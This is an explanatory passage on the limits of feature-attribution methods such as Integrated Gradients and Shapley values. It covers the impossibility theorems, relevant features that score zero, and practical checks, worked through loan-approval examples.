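Jullum and colleagues prefer to group columns by meaning, because groups based on dependence may have no practical interpretation. Groups based on meaning are easier to explain to a customer, but they are unlikely to meet the independence condition. For instance, a driver's income belongs with the personal information, but it probably helps predict the car's value.

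## What a zero score shows about the model

If the input and baseline differ only in the group and the method satisfies the null-attribution axiom, a score of zero means that the model's output is the same at both points. The model may still depend on the group. For example, let $f(x)=x(1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The output is 0 at both points, so Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value give the feature zero, but the output is 1/4 halfway between them.

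The inference also holds only for the current values of the other features. In the earlier model, missed payments count only when the applicant has no guarantor. An applicant with a guarantor correctly gets zero credit for missed payments, but the same missed payments will raise the estimated risk if the guarantor withdraws.

### Any score can go with any behaviour near the input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer questions about changes near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a rejected applicant or whether a hospital's model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. The paper gives the example of Liu and colleagues, who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's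 measure of survival.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, with the average output over a set of baselines replacing the output at a single baseline. The second is what Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity: in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, such as $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value have both properties. In such a model with a single baseline $x'$, the two properties give feature $j$ a score of $f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$, which depends on only two values of $f_j$.

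The user wants to know how the output behaves while a feature stays within a distance $\delta$ of its input value. The theorem assumes that at least some baseline values lie outside this range. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that follow any behaviour of interest inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

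Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A single feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and the range of interest 0.9 to 1.1. Each model in the table joins its listed points with straight lines:

| Behaviour near the input | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
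| rising | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| falling | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| flat | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently near the input. The last model has a different score from the first, even though the two behave identically near the input. These results are consistent with the null-attribution axiom because every score in the table equals the output change between 0 and 1, which doesn't depend on the slope near 1.

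Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups by building a function of this kind for each member and adding the functions. Each member can then have any score, so the group's sum can be any number. The extension covers only groups whose members don't interact near the input.

The theorem limits any test that relies on the scores. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output is flat or rising near the input, and answers "rising" with probability $p$ when every score is zero. The answer is right with probability $1-p$ for the flat model in the first row and $p$ for the rising model in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by its worst performance over all models of each kind, which gives

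$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for flat models, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate for rising ones. (Sensitivity here is the statistical term, unrelated to the Sensitivity axioms.) Specificity and sensitivity add up to 1 even for a coin toss that ignores the scores.

### Average models and trained networks

A worst-case bound does not show how well the scores do on the models that people use. Bilodeau and colleagues first look at the simple models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They claim that the score and the slope at the input differ in sign for more than a quarter of these models if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines $X$ is between 1/2 and 1.

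The proof also needs the baselines to average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With $n=2$ and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, equally likely, the signs disagree for about 31% of models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, the average of $X^2$ is still 0.64, but the signs disagree for only 2%. The 0.8 baseline is close to the input, so the output change between the two points usually has the same sign as the slope.

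The experiments on neural networks are stronger evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approval and the origin of wines, and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each and drew 20 test examples. They moved each feature they examined through 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of its full range in either direction, and recorded the output. From these outputs they determined the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature led to a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually widely, above the 80th percentile of a comparison sample.

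They then tried to answer the same questions from the scores, using 40 different thresholds. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, did little better than random guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, the average of the rescaled data. On some of the tables, methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to nearby outputs. On the images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

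These results are a good reason not to use complete scores to advise an applicant on what to change. They are weaker evidence against using the scores to assign credit, because the tests cover only small movements around the input, while the scores cover the whole distance from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten pixels at a time from a random sample, so the results don't show how well a score for a whole region would perform.

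### Assumptions that escape the theorem

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour far from the input shows how it behaves nearby. For such a model, Integrated Gradients scores each feature as its slope times its change from the baseline. If a feature has changed, a zero score therefore means that the model's output does not depend on it.

An analyst can also choose a baseline inside the range of interest. The bank can find the effect of paying off one overdue bill by comparing the application with a copy in which only that bill is paid. The theorem's assumption about distant baselines then fails, and a method with exact credit returns the effect of this change, but not the effect of a smaller or larger payment. A nearby baseline also doesn't help if the feature hasn't changed at all, because the unchanged-feature rule then gives it zero however the model behaves.

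Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the gradient for very small changes. They claim that for some distance $\delta$, it perfectly separates models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ within that distance from models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. But the claim requires the same distance for all models, and in their proof they choose the distance to suit one model. Whatever distance we fix, some model is flat for the first half and steep after that, so its gradient at the input is zero, like that of a constant model.

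The claim does hold if curvature is limited. If the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/(2K)$ works. The gradient then predicts the output change to within $\delta\varepsilon/4$, so a threshold of $3\varepsilon/4$ on the size of the slope separates the two kinds of model.

The most dependable alternative is to run the model at many points near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for models whose output can't change faster than some known rate. In their example, an analyst tests whether 10 watermark pixels can shift the output by more than 1% when each pixel may change by 5%. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The estimate counts points on both sides of the largest effect, so it is too low if that effect occurs at the edge of the range. The number of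 runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is impractical for large groups unless the analyst knows more about the model.

### A relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero

The theorem relies on models that may behave differently near the input than farther from it. A separate dispute concerns models with yes-or-no features, which have no such distances. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that a feature can matter to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of exactly zero.

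One of their examples works like a simple loan rule. If the applicant has a guarantor ($x_1=1$), the model approves the loan when the guarantor's record is clean ($x_2=1$). Without a guarantor, it approves the loan when the applicant's own record is clean ($x_3=1$). As a formula,

$$f = x_1x_2 + (1-x_1)x_3.$$

The input is $(1,1,1)$, and the loan is approved. Instead of a fixed baseline, Huang and Marques-Silva use an average. The value of a set of features is the average output when those features keep their input values and each of the others is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fixing $x_1$ as well changes this average as follows:

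| Features already fixed | Average before | Average after fixing $x_1$ | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_2$ | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| $x_3$ | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Having a guarantor helps if only the guarantor's record is known to be clean, and hurts if only the applicant's record is known to be clean. These effects cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 3/8 and $x_3$ scores 1/8.

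A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their input values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. The guarantor feature belongs to the first, so it is relevant despite its zero score.

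In a check of all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features at all 16 inputs, a relevant feature scored zero for at least one input in 7,800 functions (11.9%), and there were 43,008 such cases in all. The opposite error was far more common. In 99.67% of the functions, some irrelevant feature had a nonzero score, and in 61.7% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one.

The problem was less severe in classifiers built from data. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets and examined all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored zero, although irrelevant features still outranked relevant ones for 3% to 59% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. The 11.9% is a poor guide to practice because a list of all Boolean functions consists mostly of irregular ones that nobody would train.

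*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such zeros can occur with any odd number of features, three or more. The construction takes two copies of a function, each with its own features, and adds a switch that selects one copy. If both copies have the same input values, the switch scores zero. This is because every set of fixed features has a mirror image in which the copies trade places, and the switch has equal and opposite effects in the two sets, so they cancel. The loan rule is the smallest case, with the two credit records as the copies.

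This gives at least $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}}-2$ functions of $n$ features with a false zero of this kind. For nine features, that is 65,534 functions out of about $10^{154}$. The proof therefore shows that the problem persists in larger models, but not that it is common there.

Part of the disagreement is about what a score should measure. If the guarantor's record in the loan rule is bad, the input is $(1,0,1)$ and the model refuses the loan. The applicant's own clean record is irrelevant, because $\{1,2\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set. That record still scores 1/8, because it raises the average chance of approval when it is unknown whether there is a guarantor. The score is reasonable as an account of what pushed the output up or down relative to an average, but it would mislead an applicant who asks what decided the case.

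### Is the game at fault?

Marques-Silva and Huang call the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). They suspect the problem comes from counting every set of features. Any coalition of players may form in a game, but they think some sets of features should not count when explaining a model's prediction.

A more precise reply is that the fault lies in the game, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. Shapley's axioms apply to this function, not directly to the model. Janzing and colleagues make this distinction to resolve a different puzzle about Shapley values. In the loan rule, fixing $x_1$ changes the value of some sets, so $x_1$ is not a null player and the axioms don't require it to receive zero credit. They still allow zero credit, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

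A zero score can also arise without averaging over baselines. With the single baseline $(0,0,0)$, the baseline Shapley values for the loan rule are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The null-attribution axiom permits this zero because all three features change.

A different game removes the zero and keeps Shapley's formula. In this game, a set of features has the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the loan rule at $(1,1,1)$, the Shapley values are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A sufficient set stays sufficient when another feature joins it, so no feature has a negative effect that could cancel a positive one. Every relevant feature completes at least one sufficient set and gets a positive score, while an irrelevant feature completes none and gets zero.

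These scores also satisfy the null-attribution axiom for groups. Suppose that changing only the group alters the prediction. Then the features outside the group are not sufficient, but all the features together are. As the group's members join the outside features one at a time, one of them must complete a sufficient set, so that member's score is positive. No other member's score is negative, so the group's total score is positive.

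A zero in this game therefore means that changing the group alone, to any values, cannot alter the prediction at this input, which is much stronger than the axiom requires. But the scores no longer divide up the output change. They also treat every change in output alike, so a model that returns a probability would need a rule for how much change counts.

The stronger zero is hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva note that for one family of logic circuits, fast algorithms exist for the averaged Shapley values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so a fast algorithm for such a score on these circuits would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

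### Credit for what a feature reveals

Huang and Marques-Silva treat the features as independent. When features are correlated, the conditional Shapley value can credit a feature that the model does not use. This happened to $x_2$ in the earlier example, where $f=x_1$ and the two features are always equal.

Janzing and colleagues calculate that all of this credit comes from the order in which $x_2$ is learned before $x_1$, because learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ changes nothing.

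Their remedy, which comes from causal inference, is to separate the features of a real person from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Typing a different number into one field doesn't change the other fields. To measure what the model does with a feature, an analyst should therefore use the marginal version, which doesn't adjust the other entries to fit. This version gives $x_2$ zero credit.

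A conditional score of zero can be just as misleading. If the two features are always equal and $f=x_1-x_2$, the output is 0 on all real data, so each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 0. For the input $(1,1)$, the marginal values are 1/2 and −1/2. The conditional zeros are correct in that neither feature helps to predict the output on real data, but changing only one feature changes the output substantially.

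The impossibility theorem covers the marginal version. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional one, but it would need a different proof.

### Testing a method on known effects

One way to test a method before relying on its zeros is to disconnect a feature from a network, for instance by setting all its outgoing weights to zero. The model's output then no longer depends on the feature, so any credit the feature gets is false. The conditional Shapley value can fail this test when features are correlated. The test does not detect false zeros, though, so a method that gives every feature zero passes it.

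To look for false zeros, the analyst can copy one group's values from one input into a copy of another. The original and the altered copy then differ only in that group, and running the model on both gives the exact change in output. A method with exact credit must return this change as the group's score. Any data set supplies thousands of such pairs, at least some with a clear change in output, and copying groups of related columns together keeps most of the altered inputs realistic.

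When a score is compared with a removal experiment, both must use the same baseline. Let $f=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, with the input $(2,2)$ and an average of 1 for both features. With a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 2. Setting either feature to its average lowers the output by 1, so the two are equally important in the experiment. The score of 0 is still correct for the zero baseline, because returning $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output at 3. With the averages as the baseline, both features score 1, which matches the experiment.

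### Checking a particular zero

Three checks take little enough computation to run whenever a zero score matters. The first compares the sum of all the scores with the change in output, which exposes large errors in numerical integration. The second switches only the group, once by putting its input values into the baseline and once by replacing them with baseline values in the input. The third scores the group as one merged feature, which can reveal effects that cancel between members.

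The loan rule shows how much these checks can miss. From $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, the guarantor feature $x_1$ scores zero:

| Check on $x_1$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of all scores and output change | both 1 |
| Insertion effect | 0 |
| Removal effect | 0 |
| Merged score | 0, since the group has one member |
| Effect of switching $x_1$ when only $x_2$ is 1 | 1 |
| Effect of switching $x_1$ when only $x_3$ is 1 | −1 |

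The zero is consistent with the first three checks, and only the mixed inputs in the last two rows show the feature's influence. With many features, there are too many mixed inputs to try, but an analyst can sample some at random. Software that estimates Shapley values usually computes the feature's effects on such inputs but reports only their average. Reporting their spread as well would distinguish a feature that never has an effect from one whose effects cancel.

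Combining scores from many inputs is another way to find such a feature. Over the eight possible inputs to the loan rule, with the same baseline of zeros, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 1/2 at $(1,1,0)$, −1/2 at $(1,0,1)$ and 0 at the other six. These scores average to 0. Apollo Research's procedure of squaring the scores, averaging them and taking the square root gives 1/4, the same as for $x_2$.

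An analyst can square a group's summed score or square each member's score separately. Squaring the sum measures how much the group as a whole matters across the data, but it gives zero to two members that offset each other at every input, which squaring their scores separately would detect. Both methods miss an effect if the data don't include values that change the model's output. For example, with a baseline of 0, $x(1-x)$ gets a score of zero every time if the data set contains only zeros and ones.
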